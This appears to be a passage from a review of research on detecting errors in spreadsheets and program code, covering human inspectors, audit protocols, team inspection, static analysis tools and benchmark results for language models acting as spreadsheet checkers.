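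There is some evidence that people are bad at finding errors in their own work. In 1984, Allwood watched students solve statistical problems. They made few omissions, but noticed so few of them that omissions made up a disproportionate share of the errors in their final answers. In *Hitting the Wall*, 72 students prepared bids to build a wall, and 17 of their 30 errors were omissions. Eleven of those omissions came from overlooking that the crew had two people. Panko then gave most of the students 20 minutes of instruction in finding errors and asked them to check their own bids. Only three of the 19 with incorrect bids corrected them.

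The students were rereading their own work, so that result is not purely about omissions. Panko suspects that whatever led them to make an error also kept them from seeing it. A person who has misread the instructions once may misread them again, while another reader might do better.

Errors that require knowledge of the subject present a similar difficulty. The CPAs in the 1993 experiment were better than the other participants at finding accounting errors, presumably because they knew what the accounts ought to look like. But people can do well on such errors when they are given the relevant rule. Bishop and McDaid's instructions stated, for instance, that only employees in two categories could receive overtime pay. Their professionals corrected 85% of the breaches of such rules, a higher rate than for any other kind of error.

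The mix of errors therefore matters when an auditor applies these rates. In an experiment by Panko and Halverson, 45% of the errors people made while building spreadsheets were logic errors, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions. At the rough rates in *Thinking is Bad*, one reader would find 38% to 50% of these errors, well below the 60% average. That estimate is probably somewhat pessimistic. Aurigemma and Panko's students found 48% of natural planning errors, compared with 69% of execution errors. Planning errors are a broader class than omissions, but a 48% rate is hard to reconcile with readers finding practically no modelling errors.

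### How much expertise helps

Galletta and colleagues designed their 1993 experiment to separate the effects of accounting expertise and spreadsheet expertise. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but were no better at finding errors in formulas, which is surprising because they should know formulas best. People with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the shortest time. Panko wrote in a 2016 summary that spreadsheet experience had no effect on how many errors people found. That is a little too strong, because Galletta and colleagues reported that both kinds of expertise contributed to the overall rate at which people found errors.

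Bishop and McDaid found that professionals corrected 79% of the formula errors and averaged 28 minutes, while students corrected 63% and averaged 36 minutes. The professionals' correction rate for formula errors was also 25 percentage points higher than that of Howe and Simkin's students.

Bishop and McDaid suggest that the two results may differ because the researchers identified experts differently. Galletta and colleagues relied on people's own ratings of their expertise, whereas Bishop and McDaid chose professionals they knew had built and used spreadsheets at work. This explanation is plausible because in *Hitting the Wall*, 65% of the students rated their spreadsheet expertise in the top three points of a seven-point scale, and those who made errors rated themselves about as highly as those who did not. If self-ratings are such a poor measure of ability, a comparison based on them could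 easily miss a real difference.

Other explanations are possible. The 1993 experiment had at most 12 errors of all kinds, so it may have had too few formula errors to detect a moderate difference. Bishop and McDaid planted 26. Their professionals also differed from the students in more than spreadsheet experience, since eight of the 13 were accountants. Bishop and McDaid reply that the spreadsheet required little specialist knowledge and that the students were studying accounting. That weakens the objection, but years of working with payrolls and budgets might still help someone notice an implausible figure.

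Bishop and McDaid also counted only errors that people corrected, and experts may be better at repairing formulas as well as at finding errors. One formula in the projection worksheet referred to the wrong cell on another worksheet and multiplied by four a figure already multiplied by four. Eleven of the 13 professionals noticed a problem, but only five corrected it. The other six made the wrong change, and four of them fixed the reference but left in the multiplication. Only 12% of the students corrected the formula, though some of the others may have noticed a problem too.

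The rest of the evidence is mixed. In Purser and Chadwick's study, experienced users found a much higher share of errors than novices did. Howe and Simkin looked for characteristics that would predict how well people found each kind of error, but none was statistically significant. Practice at inspection may help more than general experience. Powell and colleagues report that the people in Teo and Lee-Partridge's experiments got better with practice, and improved more on logic errors and omissions than on mechanical errors.

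On balance, expertise probably helps, and Bishop and McDaid's result is the better guide to what working professionals can do. But it comes from only 13 people, and even they failed to correct more than a quarter of the errors, or 23% excluding the spelling mistakes they thought irrelevant.

#### A formula that professionals checked twice

One of the errors that professionals missed was in a formula that tested whether office expenses were over a limit. Instructions on the spreadsheet gave the limit as 70,000, but the formula was:

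=IF(F10+F18>7000,"Exceeds Limit","Within Limit")

A reader only had to add a zero to correct the error. Nearly all the professionals went to the cell exactly twice, but only 38% of them corrected it. Those who did spent an average of 14 seconds there on the first visit and 12 on the second, and the others spent slightly less. Nobody made the right correction on the second visit.

The students did better, with about 20 of 34 (58%) correcting the formula, compared with five of the 13 professionals. A difference this size in such small groups could easily be chance, but Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic so easily that they did not look carefully at the number.

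The timing is more useful for planning an audit. These professionals selected the cell, looked at it for several seconds and later came back to it, but gained nothing from the second look. This is only one cell, but it suggests that a record of which cells an inspector has visited can overstate how well the inspector has checked them. It also suggests that asking the same person to look again may not help much unless they have a different question in mind.

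### How much inspectors think they have found

People who inspect spreadsheets also tend to overestimate how well they have done. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, found that students who inspected a spreadsheet alone caught only 63% of its errors and were overconfident.

Researchers have measured overconfidence in more detail among people who build spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Errors* describes an experiment in which Panko and Featherman asked students to estimate the chance that they had made an error in a spreadsheet they had just built. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the students had made one. When the researchers later asked the class who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands. The gap may be a different size for professionals who inspect somebody else's spreadsheet, since these were students judging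 their own work.

Inspectors get one-sided feedback, because they know about each error they find but not about the ones they miss. Someone who has found six errors may feel thorough whether there were seven or twenty. Someone who has found none may conclude that there were none, and careless readers are the most likely to do so.

Time spent testing can create the same impression. In an unpublished study that Panko mentions, builders often said they did not see how their spreadsheets could contain an error after they had spent "so much time" testing them. When the interviewer asked whether testing had taken 20% to 40% of their working time, the share Panko thinks spreadsheets will need, they typically said that would be crazy.

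An auditor should therefore give little weight to an inspector's feeling that a spreadsheet has no errors left. Feedback on the inspector's earlier work, such as the share of planted errors they found in a similar spreadsheet, is much better evidence.

### Proofreading and program code

Proofreading shows roughly how well people find errors in material they know extremely well. *Thinking is Bad* puts the detection rate at 85% to 95% for misspellings that do not form a word, such as "ther" for "there", and at about 70% for those that do, such as "love" for "live". The rate for grammatical errors is far lower. Panko's 2016 figures for spelling are a little lower, at 81% for simple errors and 66% for more complex ones. People also do worse with longer words and more complex text.

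Most spreadsheet errors are like "love" typed for "live", which a reader has to understand the sentence to catch, whereas "ther" is recognisably wrong on its own. The wall sheet's reference to the lava rock price, for instance, is a valid formula, so an inspector has to understand the sheet to see the error. *Spreadsheet Errors* reports that detection rates approach 90% only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas, and are much lower for similar errors in long formulas.

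Program code is a closer comparison, but Panko's summaries disagree on what share of its errors a lone reader finds. *Hitting the Wall* put the share at about half in 1996. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007), a 2006 conference paper, put it at 40% or less. *Thinking is Bad* gave 40% to 60% in 2008, and the 2016 paper gave 20% to 40%.

The sources don't show that later research lowered the estimate. *Thinking is Bad* gives a range of 40% to 60% and cites only Panko's own website on human error for it. Aurigemma and Panko repeated that range in 2010 and cited the 2006 conference paper, although the figure there is 40% or less. The range of 20% to 40% is based on the same seven studies as the 2006 figure, all published between 1978 and 1997. In one of them, by Johnson and Tjahjono, people working alone caught 23% of the planted errors.

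The lower range is the better one to use because named experiments support it, but it is still rough. The estimate of about half in *Hitting the Wall* drew on work by Myers, Selby and Tjahjono, who also worked on some of the seven studies, so Panko seems to have interpreted some of the same research in two ways. At least one of the seven, by Porter, Votta and Basili, was about inspecting software requirements documents, not code. The rate could still be around 50% for some programs and some readers.

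These figures make code look harder to inspect than spreadsheets, where inspectors find 60% of errors on average. Code may be harder, or the spreadsheet researchers may have planted easier errors. Galletta and colleagues planted simple, conspicuous errors, and their participants still missed nearly half. Panko's summaries include no study that gave the same readers equally difficult errors in both forms. Without such a study, a cautious planner would assume that one person reading a program module with ten errors will miss six to eight.

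## Choosing what to read, in what order and how fast

One inspector will probably miss a third or more of the errors, so how that inspector spends the available time matters. Most formula cells in a large workbook are copies of other cells, and some errors stand out in a picture of a worksheet's layout before anyone reads a formula. An inspector can also choose whether to use a checklist and how fast to read. Researchers have tested most of these choices, though rarely on the same material.

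### An order for reading, tried on 50 workbooks

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, describe a way to audit a finished workbook without help from its builder. They tried it on more than 100 workbooks while revising it, and report what their auditors found in 50. The auditors were business and engineering students and recent graduates who had used Excel for several years and had about ten hours of training in the procedure. They used two commercial programs. XL Analyst gives a summary of a workbook with general warnings, while Spreadsheet Professional draws a map of each worksheet and runs 25 tests on its cells. The procedure has eleven steps:

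1. Run both programs.
2. Copy selected results onto a record sheet.
3. Write down the purpose of the workbook and of each worksheet.
4. List the Excel functions that the workbook uses.
5. Follow up the warnings from XL Analyst.
6. Study the maps for errors.
7. Follow up the cells that Spreadsheet Professional's tests flagged.
8. Read every formula not yet reviewed.
9. Change some inputs and see how the results respond.
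10. Rate the workbook's design.
11. Record the time taken and anything unusual.

A spreadsheet map replaces the content of each cell with a code that marks it as a label, a number or a formula, and shows which formulas are copies. If a row uses the same formula for every month except July, where somebody typed a number over it, the auditor can see the break in the pattern at a glance.

A map of the wall sheet would reveal nothing, because none of the four formulas is a copy of another. But one of the 25 tests checks for inputs that no formula uses, and it would flag the brick price in B5, because the brick cost formula uses the lava rock price instead. Another test checks for numbers inside formulas and might flag the bid formula for containing a 1, though the 1 is not the formula's error. No test would flag the missing benefits.

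Powell and colleagues originally told auditors to start from a workbook's output and follow the chain of cells that produced it. They took this idea from the UK tax agency HM Customs and Excise, whose auditors checked spreadsheets that small businesses used for their tax returns. Those spreadsheets all dealt with the same subject, but many of the workbooks that Powell and colleagues collected had hundreds of outputs and no single chain, so their auditors had no obvious place to start.

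Spreadsheets from the energy company Enron suggest that a single chain of dependencies often covers little of a workbook. Investigators released thousands of them, attached to company emails, after Enron collapsed. Jansen (2015), in *Enron versus EUSES*, found that the median formula in this collection depends, directly or through other formulas, on only three cells. One formula, however, depends on 22,702, too many for anyone to trace by hand.

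Powell and colleagues had also expected that trying different inputs would find many errors, and had planned to do it early. Their experience was mostly with models built for making decisions, which have clear inputs and outputs. In many of the working spreadsheets, auditors could not tell which numbers were inputs and which were outputs. The method found few errors, so it became step 9, and the published breakdown of how auditors found the errors omits it. The method can also introduce errors. Panko (2006) points out in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* that testers sometimes have to type numbers over formulas, and if they forget to restore one, the spreadsheet will be wrong every time somebody uses it afterwards.

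The tax auditors saved time by reading selectively. They could abandon an audit if errors seemed unlikely or unimportant, or if a full audit would cost too much, and they paid special attention to 14 kinds of high-risk cell. Panko objects to reading only the risky parts of a spreadsheet, because errors do not occur only, or even mainly, in those parts. The findings from the 50 workbooks partly support both views. Auditors found that people often misused functions such as IF and VLOOKUP, but they also found many simple formulas that referred to blank or incorrect cells. Auditors can therefore use risk to decide what to read first, but it is less reliable for deciding what to skip.

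### What each step found

The auditors found 483 errors in 47 of the 50 workbooks, counting each mistake once no matter how many cells it had spread to. The errors affected 4,855 of the 270,722 formula cells, or 1.8%. The table shows how many errors each method found.

| Kind of error | Maps | Spreadsheet Professional tests | XL Analyst warnings | Reading the remaining formulas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
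| Number typed into a formula | 93 | 56 | 6 | 27 | 182 |
| Reference to the wrong cell | 40 | 83 | 8 | 28 | 159 |
| Wrong logic | 59 | 24 | 0 | 23 | 106 |
| Copying or pasting | 11 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Factor left out of a formula | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong input data | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| All errors | 214 | 169 | 14 | 86 | 483 |

(The totals in the last row are the sums of the columns. The paper prints slightly different ones, such as 166 for the tests.)

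The maps revealed 44% of the errors, the tests about 34%, and reading the remaining formulas 18%. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because the auditors read only the formulas they had not already reviewed. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that reading would have found more errors if it had come first, but they still believe that software finds errors far more effectively than unassisted reading. They may well be right, but their study cannot show it, because nobody read the same workbooks without the software. It does show that an auditor who stopped after using the software would have missed at least 18% of the errors.

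More than a third of the errors were numbers typed into formulas, which many people would call bad practice rather than error. Leaving them out hardly changes the methods' shares, with maps at 40%, tests at 38% and reading at 20%. Some of the other errors may not have been errors either, since the auditors had no contact with the builders. When the same research group asked builders in the study of 25 workbooks, only 31% of the issues turned out to be errors.

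Omissions made up less than 3% of the errors, compared with 31% in Panko and Halverson's experiment. The definitions differ, and the auditors also had no specifications to check the workbooks against.

Spreadsheet Professional's tests produced 62,719 flags, of which 90% pointed to cells that the auditors considered correct. The tests also missed 64% of the cells with errors. The flags were still useful, because one in ten pointed to an error, while one formula cell in 56 contained an error. This comparison is rough, since several tests can flag the same cell.

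The 50 audits took about 162 hours. Even if the auditors had spent all of that time looking at flags, they would have had about nine seconds for each, so they must have dismissed many of them in groups. It would make sense to start with the most precise tests, such as the one for formulas that referred to blank cells, where 285 of 316 flags marked real reference errors. Powell and colleagues found that changing how the program recognised copied formulas had a large effect on the number of flags but not on the number of errors found. Some auditors preferred many flags and others few.

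Audits took 3.25 hours on average, including the time to record the errors, and ranged from 48 minutes to more than 15 hours. Powell and colleagues conclude that an effective audit is possible in 5 to 10 hours, which lends some support to Aurigemma and Panko's criticism that these audits were too short.

### Which cells people skip

People who choose their own order for inspecting a spreadsheet skip much of it. In *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) went back to their recordings of professionals and students and coloured each cell by the share of people who had inspected it, counting a cell as inspected if someone selected it for more than 0.3 seconds.

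People looked at formulas more than at data, and most of all at sums and bottom-line figures. They paid less attention to formulas that produced text, such as a warning that spending was over a limit. When a formula was repeated down a column or across a row, people checked the first cell, but far fewer checked the rest. The professionals did this too, though less than the students.

An inspector can sensibly skip copied formulas if they really are copies, but a row of numbers looks the same whether or not somebody has changed one of its formulas, so the inspector should look at a map of the formulas first. At NYNEX, Hicks's team read one cell of each group in detail and then checked that the others were consistent with it.

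An exact copy of a correct formula can still be wrong. Suppose C2 contains =B2*B10, where B10 is a tax rate. Copying the formula down one row gives =B3*B11, which no longer uses the tax rate. A map shows an unbroken column of copies, and an inspector who reads only the first cell sees a correct formula. Reading the last cell of the group as well would catch this error.

Bishop and McDaid also found that people who inspected more cells corrected more errors. Coverage, the share of cells inspected, accounted for 62% of the variation in the share of errors people corrected. An extra ten percentage points of coverage was associated with an increase of about eight percentage points in the share of errors corrected.

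Bishop and McDaid tested whether getting people to visit more cells would help them correct more errors. They built a button that highlighted the cells a person had not yet inspected, gave it to eight software students and had another eight work without it. Average coverage was 90% with the button and 64% without it. If visiting more cells led people to correct more errors, the earlier correlation would predict a gain of about 20 percentage points. The students corrected 62% of errors with the button and 59% without it. This difference was much smaller than predicted and not statistically significant, though a trial this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

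The correlation could be misleading, because careful people probably visit more cells and also think harder about each one. Part of it is also automatic, since a person has to select a cell to correct it. The recordings measure reading imperfectly. They do not show whether somebody switched Excel to display all the formulas at once, and 0.3 seconds is hardly long enough to understand a formula. A coverage map is therefore most useful for showing which cells nobody has read.

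### Giving the reader something to do

Software engineers have compared three ways of reading. In "ad hoc" reading, inspectors get no guidance and rely on their own experience. In checklist reading, they also work through a list of questions, such as whether every variable has a value before the program uses it. In scenario reading, they follow instructions for finding a particular class of error or for carrying out a task with the document.

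Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, tested all three methods with 48 graduate students and 18 professional developers. Teams of three inspected the requirements for a water-level monitor, which contained 42 known errors, and for a car's cruise control, which contained 26. None of the errors had been planted. Each person read alone for up to two hours before the team met. In the scenario teams, each member looked for one class of error: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

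| Readers and document | Unguided | Checklist | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenario teams found the most errors in all four comparisons, and checklist teams found the fewest. For the students, the difference between a checklist and unguided reading could have been due to chance. Each figure for the professionals is an average of only two teams, so its exact size means little. Surprisingly, the professionals did worse than the students, possibly because the requirements were mostly in a formal notation and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

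Porter and Votta estimated that their scenarios covered only about half of the errors that the checklist did. Yet the student teams using scenarios found 57% of the errors in the water-level document, so they must have found some outside their narrow assignments.

Experiments have disagreed about whether scenarios help readers find errors. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich cite five experiments on scenarios for particular classes of error in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (1999). Two of the five found no advantage. The students in those two lacked experience of the subject and had to learn too many new things at once. A combined analysis of all five still favoured scenarios, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain. In another experiment, Cheng and Jeffery based their scenarios on a method of measuring software by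 its inputs, outputs and files. Unguided readers found more errors than those using the scenarios, which Cheng and Jeffery attributed to differences in experience between the groups.

Laitenberger and colleagues compared reading program code with a checklist and reading it from a particular perspective, with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in three groups of 20. Each developer read one module with a checklist of 27 questions and another from a perspective. Someone reading as a "code analyst" worked out what each function did, wrote it down and compared it with the specification. Someone reading as a "tester" devised test cases and traced them through the code by hand. The modules contained 8 to 16 known errors, mostly planted.

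In all three groups, pairs who read from the two perspectives found more errors than pairs who used checklists, by about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points (calculated from the paper's effect sizes and standard deviations). The 9-point difference was not statistically significant, even by the study's lenient standard of a 10% chance of a false positive. Reading from a perspective took individuals 26% longer than using a checklist in the first group and 12% longer in the second, but 10% less time in the third. Because the pairs found more errors, the time per error was lower with perspectives in every group, though the difference was clear in only one.

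The Bosch study had no unguided readers, so it does not show whether the checklist helped. It also does not separate the effect of active reading from that of giving two people different tasks. But the results from the three groups agree with one another and with most of the earlier work, and the participants were professionals reading their own company's code. The evidence for giving inspectors a task is considerably better than the evidence for giving them a checklist.

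None of these experiments used spreadsheets, but the idea is easy to apply to the wall sheet. One reader could list every cost in the instructions and look for its cell, and would find that the benefits have none. Another could work out a bid by hand from round numbers. With a cost of $100 and a profit of 30%, that reader would get $130, while the sheet's formula gives $142.86. Both tasks also produce written notes. Laitenberger and colleagues used such notes to check that people had read as instructed, and notes are better evidence of reading than a record of mouse clicks.

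### How fast to read

In 1976, Michael Fagan published the standard method for inspecting program code. The code's author explains it to a team, whose members read it separately and then meet to agree on a list of errors. Panko reports that the separate reading is often limited to about two hours, and that modules should be about 100 to 400 lines long. Reading one module in a two-hour session would mean reading 50 to 200 lines an hour, which includes the common rule of thumb of 100.

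Panko cites three studies of industrial inspections, by Basili and Perricone, Russell, and Weller, as strong evidence that people find fewer errors when they read faster. A fourth, by Barnard and Price, reports that results get much worse when modules are too long. In records like these, part of the apparent effect of speed could come from the code itself, since teams may read simple code quickly and find few errors because it has few.

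An experiment can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same material. When Panko required students to inspect a spreadsheet for 45 minutes, they found 63% of the errors. Another group, who could stop when they felt they had done all they could, took 32 minutes on average and found 52%. Panko does not give the size of the second group or explain how students came to be in it, so the comparison is not conclusive. But it suggests that people stop when they could still find more errors, and a minimum inspection time is easy to enforce.

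The developers at Bosch read much faster than 100 lines an hour. Dividing the average module size by the average reading time gives about 180 to 400 lines an hour, depending on the group and the method. Pairs still found 58% to 78% of the errors on average. They might have found more at a slower pace, but the results give no evidence that detection falls sharply above 100 lines an hour.

A pace limit is also a poor way to compare people, since Bishop and McDaid's professionals were both faster and more thorough than the students. It is more useful for planning how long an audit needs than for judging whether someone read too fast.

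Checking a spreadsheet at 100 formulas an hour allows 36 seconds per formula. Jansen suggests that a formula is comparable to a line of code, and the median formula in the Enron collection has only 18 characters. Thirty-six seconds is probably ample for reading a formula that short, but checking it can take a long time if the reader has to find out what it should contain.

#### Long watches and rare errors

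Attention fades when people read slowly for hours. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people who watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps, missed more jumps after the first half hour. Limiting inspection sessions to an hour or two is consistent with this result, although watching a pointer is much more monotonous than reading formulas.

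People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. People gave up sooner on each picture when tools were rare. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests many of the misses were hasty responses. Later experiments with more realistic pictures of luggage still found an effect when people could make corrections.

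This matters for the detection rates in spreadsheet experiments because those spreadsheets contained many errors. At an error rate of 1%, someone reading a real workbook might check 100 unique formulas before reaching a wrong one. If rarity affects formula reading as it affects picture searches, people will find a smaller share of the errors in real workbooks than in the experiments. The size of the difference is unknown, since an inspector can reread a formula and has far longer to think about it than someone glancing at a picture.

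### What it would cost to read everything

For *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014) extracted 51,572 Excel files from Enron's email archive. After removing duplicates and files they could not open, they had 15,770. Of these, 9,120 contained formulas, in a total of 20,277,835 cells.

Reading all of these cells once, at 100 an hour, would take about 203,000 hours. One inspector who reads for two two-hour sessions a day, 220 days a year, would need 230 years.

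Only 913,472 of the formulas are unique, so reading each one once would take one person about 9,100 hours, or just over ten years. Most of the time saved by skipping copies carries little risk if software confirms which cells are copies and someone checks that the references in them were meant to move.

In the audit of 50 workbooks, auditors covered about 1,670 formula cells an hour, including copies. At that pace, auditing the Enron collection would take about 12,000 hours. This is reasonably close to the estimate above, considering that the auditors also had to fill in record sheets and rate each workbook's design.

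A quarter of the Enron workbooks with formulas would take most of the reading time. According to Jansen, the median workbook has 128 formula cells but only 14 unique formulas, which would take about eight minutes to read. Three-quarters of the workbooks have at most 50 unique formulas each, and Jansen's quartiles imply that an inspector could read all the unique formulas in those workbooks in at most 1,600 hours. The workbook with the most unique formulas has 6,862 and would take about 69 hours by itself.

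These estimates cover only formulas, and the collection also has about 77 million cells containing labels and data.

Those ten years also allow only one reading. If 2% of the unique formulas contain an error, there are about 18,000 errors to find. An inspector who catches 60% of them would find about 11,000 and miss about 7,000.

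## Adding inspectors, software and AI readers

An inspector who detects 60% of errors would miss about 7,000 in the Enron formulas. If a second inspector found 60% of those, about 2,900 would remain, and a third working at the same rate would leave about 1,200. Real teams do worse because people tend to miss the same errors.

### The pooling formula

Suppose that *k* inspectors read separately, that each has the same probability *p* of finding a given error, and that whether one finds it does not affect the others' chances of finding it. The probability that all of them miss it is then (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is the same for every error, this is also the share of errors that the group should find on average.

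| Detection rate of one reader | Two readers | Three readers | Five readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 67% |
| 40% | 64% | 78% | 92% |
| 60% | 84% | 94% | 99% |

Each extra reader costs as much as the last but finds fewer new errors. If each reader finds 60% of the errors, the second adds 24 percentage points, the third about ten and the fourth about four. The formula is still optimistic because it treats all errors as equally easy to find, and in Anderson's experiment some were much harder to find than others.

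### Sixty students in groups of three

In Panko's 1999 experiment, 60 students working alone found, on average, 63% of the eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. They then met in 20 groups of three to inspect it again together, and the groups found 83%. The formula predicts 1 − 0.37³, or 95%, so the groups missed more than three times as many errors as predicted.

Differences in difficulty could account for the whole gap. Suppose that half the errors are easy, each found by 95% of people, and half are hard, each found by 31%. One reader then finds 63% on average. Three readers find nearly all of the easy errors but only 67% of the hard ones (1 − 0.69³), or 84% overall. Any mix of easy and hard errors has this effect because the chance that *k* readers all miss an error, (1 − *p*)^*k*, is a convex function of *p*, the chance that one reader finds it. Its average over unequal errors is therefore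 never lower than its value at the average *p*. Based on the detection rate for each error in Anderson's results, three readers would be expected to find 66%, compared with 75% if every error had been equally hard.

A different mix fits Panko's figures just as well. If nobody can find 16% of the errors, and each reader has a 75% chance of finding any one of the rest, one reader again finds 63% and three find 83%. But six readers would find 95% of the errors under the earlier mix and at most 84% under this one. Panko reports that working in groups helped most with the errors that were hard to find, which favours the earlier mix. Still, the results for one and three readers are not enough to predict safely how six would perform.

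The groups found no errors in discussion that their members had not already found alone, and one group "lost" an error that a member had found. With 20 groups and eight errors, a single loss lowers the average by only about half a percentage point, so it does not explain the gap. Panko asks whether the group meeting is necessary. Merging each group's three individual lists would have found at least as many of the errors in this spreadsheet.

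### One, two or four developers

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, varied the size of inspection teams on a real project. The project was a compiler for telephone-switch software at Lucent Technologies, and it involved more than 55,000 new lines of code. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, the researchers randomly assigned pieces of about 300 lines to teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to two separate teams.

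Pairs of reviewers found more errors per thousand lines than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two people who inspected in separate sessions did about as well as two who worked as a team, which agrees with Panko's finding that people do not need to sit together. Repairing the first team's errors before the second team started brought no clear benefit, and doing so with two-person teams doubled the median wait from 10 working days to 20.

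The result for teams of four is puzzling, because reviewers on the same team hardly ever found the same error, so four people should have found about twice as many as two. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams may have thrown out real errors at their meetings, since teams of four dismissed a larger share of what their members had reported. The result could also be due to chance, because the experiment compared 26 inspections by pairs with 13 by teams of four, each of different code with an unknown number of errors. The experiment is good evidence against relying on one reader, but weaker evidence against paying for a third and fourth.

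The Lucent meetings were also more productive than Panko's. Reviewers first noticed 30% of the errors during the meetings, compared with earlier estimates of 25% and 5%. One reviewer at each meeting paraphrased the code a few lines at a time, so some of the gain may have come from a careful second reading, which one person could do alone. Panko had taken steps to prevent hasty reading in the first phase, which may have left fewer errors for the groups to find.

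People at the meetings also had to deal with many false alarms. Only 18% of the issues they recorded were errors in what the code did, while 60% concerned readability or coding style and 22% needed no change. Porter and colleagues suggest leaving much of this work to automated tools or written standards.

People with different knowledge are likely to miss different errors. Aurigemma and Panko report that the US Army Corps of Engineers got into legal trouble after opponents inspected its planning models and found errors. The Corps then required teams of subject experts and software or spreadsheet professionals to inspect each new model. Each inspection took a few hundred hours. In the wall example, a contractor who knows about employee benefits would probably add more to a team than a third spreadsheet expert.

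### Software that flags suspicious cells

Static analysis tools search a spreadsheet or program for patterns that often indicate an error, such as a formula that refers to a blank cell. They are much cheaper than human inspectors, and some writers have proposed using them instead of full inspection.

Nixon and O'Hara made that case in 2001 after planting 17 errors in a version of a company's spreadsheet. They counted a tool as successful if its output revealed an error, or nearly did. By this measure, SpACE, the tax auditors' program, found 84% of the errors, Spreadsheet Detective 80%, Operis Analysis Kit 65%, and Excel Auditor 27% using only its automatic functions. Two of the four tools therefore did better than most human inspectors have done in experiments. But Nixon had planted the errors and also judged whether most of the tools had revealed them, and a vague warning about a cell is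 much more helpful to someone who already knows what is wrong with it.

Aurigemma and Panko got nearly the opposite result with the 97 natural errors in their 44 student income statements. Students who each inspected one statement without software found 54 of the errors. For the software test, five students who had nearly finished a course on spreadsheet development ran Excel's Error Check and Spreadsheet Professional on all 44 statements. They knew where every error was and only had to judge whether each program had flagged it usefully. They were told to give the software the benefit of the doubt.

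| Errors | Share that people found | Useful flags, as a share of all chances |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 errors | 56% | 0.5% |
| 81 planning errors | 48% | 0.25% |
| 16 execution errors | 69% | 1.9% |

(The two lower rows account for only 50 of the 54 errors that people found, because the researchers could not classify four. The human rates by kind are therefore slightly too low.)

The two columns measure different things. With 97 errors, five students and two programs, there were 970 chances for a student to record a useful flag. One student recorded five, and the other four, with the same programs and spreadsheets, recorded none. If one lenient student's judgement is enough to count an error as found, the software found at most five of the 97, or 5%. This is ten times the published figure but still far below what people found.

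Most of the natural errors were planning errors, which leave little in a formula for a program to flag, while the errors in Nixon and O'Hara's study were mostly of kinds that the tools were designed to find. Both the software and the people did better on execution errors than on planning errors, so the software did little to make up for the people's weaknesses.

Aurigemma and Panko formally tested only the flagging functions, not spreadsheet maps, although maps and automatic tests together revealed most of the errors found in the audit of 50 workbooks. Maps might not have helped much in this test, because a two-year income statement has little repetition for a map to display. In a workbook with 60 monthly columns, they could be the best tool available. However, the auditors of the 50 workbooks had no specifications and may have missed many of the planning errors that software cannot find.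 If so, their results would overstate the share of errors that software reveals.

Software is worth running for the errors that people overlook. In Anderson's experiment, 11 tools found an average of 27% of the planted errors, while people found 37%. But the tools caught a number stored as text 82% of the time, compared with 15% for people. Software companies use static analysis this way, as a first screen before testing and inspection.

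### Language models as spreadsheet inspectors

Large language models can read labels and instructions as well as formulas, so in principle they could find planning errors that static analysis cannot.

In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) gave 20 models a simple profit-and-loss sheet for a computer-chip factory with 12 planted errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, while the weakest model found two. On average, the models found 67% of the errors, slightly above the average for people in other experiments. The better models were good at spotting wrong formulas, but many missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500, an error that a person who knew the product would probably notice.

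Thorne also showed the models a set of formulas for classifying triangles, which contained four errors. The formulas used named variables instead of cell addresses. One formula was supposed to return the shortest side but returned the wrong variable, and another had the same kind of error for the middle side. None of the models noticed either error. Each model got a single prompt with no chance to check its work, and all the models are now old.

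*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested newer models on much larger workbooks. It includes 100 debugging tasks, in which financial experts planted errors in workbooks with an average of 21 worksheets. The models could run code and inspect any cell, but nobody told them what kinds of error to look for or where. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, corrected 50% of the cells that needed changing and fully repaired 12% of the workbooks. An AI system classified Claude Opus 4.6's failures, most often as inspecting too little or changing the wrong cells.

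These figures are not detection rates. An average task required changes to 657 cells, most of which were presumably wrong because of a few errors elsewhere, and the models had to repair errors as well as find them. In one of the hardest categories, formulas that displayed an error message such as #REF!, Claude corrected only 18% of the cells. Such errors are easy to see, so the difficulty must have been in working out the correct formula.

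Newer models still have trouble finding everything relevant in a workbook. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested models on 70 questions that professionals had written about complete workbooks and data files. An attempt passed only if the answer met every requirement, which often meant listing every item of some kind and no others. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38% of its attempts, 28 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in *SpreadsheetBench 2*. In one task, a different model was asked to list the tenancies whose rent would change and omitted three that qualified only through a clause on another worksheet. A filter had hidden one of the three tenancies.

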